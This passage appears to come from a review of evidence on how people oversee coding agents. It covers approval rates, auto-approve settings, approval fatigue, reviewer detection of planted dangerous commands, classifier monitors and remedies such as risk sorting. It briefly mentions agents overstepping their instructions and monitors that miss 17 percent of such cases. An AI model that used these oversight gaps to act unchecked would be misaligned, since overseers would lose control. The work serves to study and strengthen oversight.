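For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe older agents.

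The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, then agreed on a plan and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because the tasks were small, and did most of their checking afterwards. They found the checking hard because they had not written the code. Each time the agent corrected something, it might also have changed other parts of the code, so they felt they had to read everything again.

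The developers took four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit."

The experiments show how the first two shortcuts can fail. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable, and every silent defect in the programming study passed the tests. But a shortcut may be sensible when little is at stake. One developer let the agent "run wild" on demonstration software, while another read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. The interviews can't show how many errors any of the developers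 missed.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. These rates suggest that people approve by habit, but don't prove that people miss errors.

Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless requests, has an approval rate of 97 percent, and so does one who approves all ten and refuses 30 harmless requests. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so the planted command is much better evidence than an approval rate. Similarly, a rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

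Users' settings show more directly whether anyone is checking an agent's commands. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, so a hazard analysis that listed "user approves each command" as a safeguard would be wrong about those sessions.

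In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to intervening when necessary.

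This is plausible, but not every interruption means the user caught an error. Only 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow or they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3 percent of turns. The data don't show how many errors they let through.

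### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. Reliable oversight requires attention, an accurate picture of what the agent is doing, and skill at the task itself. Agents produce more material than people can follow and keep asking for approval, so users stop reading closely, a problem called approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, adds to the problem. Users also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake. The paper adds that poor oversight could also feed back into the training of later models.

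The claim about attention fits the data fairly well. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, so the drop may partly reflect which testers got that far rather than how tired they were.

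Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern over a shorter period. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. That one success may have made them relax. But the second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

These data offer much less support for a loss of skill. Skill matters, since advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who seldom did. Participants also improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but if skill were steadily declining, performance should have fallen. None of these studies followed the same people for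 months or years, so they could not have detected a gradual loss of skill.

### How one check can weaken another

If attention declines with the number of requests, an extra check can reduce the value of the checks a company already has. Suppose the detection rate falls steadily from 17 to 5 percent over the first 50 requests and then stays there. A reviewer's ten riskiest requests carry $1,000 in expected losses, and fifty others carry $300 between them. If the reviewer sees only the ten, their average detection rate is about 16 percent and they avert about $158. If they see all sixty in random order, the average falls to 10 percent and they avert $130. They do six times the work and prevent less harm. (The losses are invented, and the steady fall is an assumption.)

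Automation bias can have the same effect on reviewers who aren't tired. They may look less carefully when they see that the tests have passed or that every requirement has a green check mark.

Anthropic's figures also show that a person may add little to a good automatic check. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent, against 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. The testers caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands but only 5 percent of those the classifier missed, slightly worse than Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts. The testers were not relying on the classifier, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

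### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework prepared for the Australian government. It proposes limiting reviewers' workload, sorting items by risk, and inserting known-bad items to measure how often reviewers catch them.

None of the experiments tested a limit on reviewers' workload, although the decline in Anthropic's test is a reason to try one. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops did not establish whether these approaches caught more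 errors.

A company can't set the limit from the agent's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A company with 500 tasks a day would have to review 196 of them with the first system and 148 with the second.

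Sorting by risk has better evidence, though mostly as a replacement for human approval. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If that rate held for a company with 20,000 tool calls a day, a person who reviewed only the blocked calls would see about 80 false alarms and spend 40 minutes on them, at thirty seconds each. Reviewing every call at that pace would take 167 hours. But the classifier also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the reviewer would never see those. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. None of these studies tested whether reviewers who receive only the riskiest requests catch more of them, as Doshi and colleagues' tiers assume.

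Known-bad items clearly work for measuring how well reviewers catch errors, both in clinics and in Anthropic's study. They might also keep reviewers alert. The improvement between rounds in the programming study suggests people benefit from learning what they missed, but the results after a visible failure suggest the effect may fade quickly. A company could test this by telling a random half of its reviewers whenever they miss a known-bad item, then comparing how many later ones each half catches.
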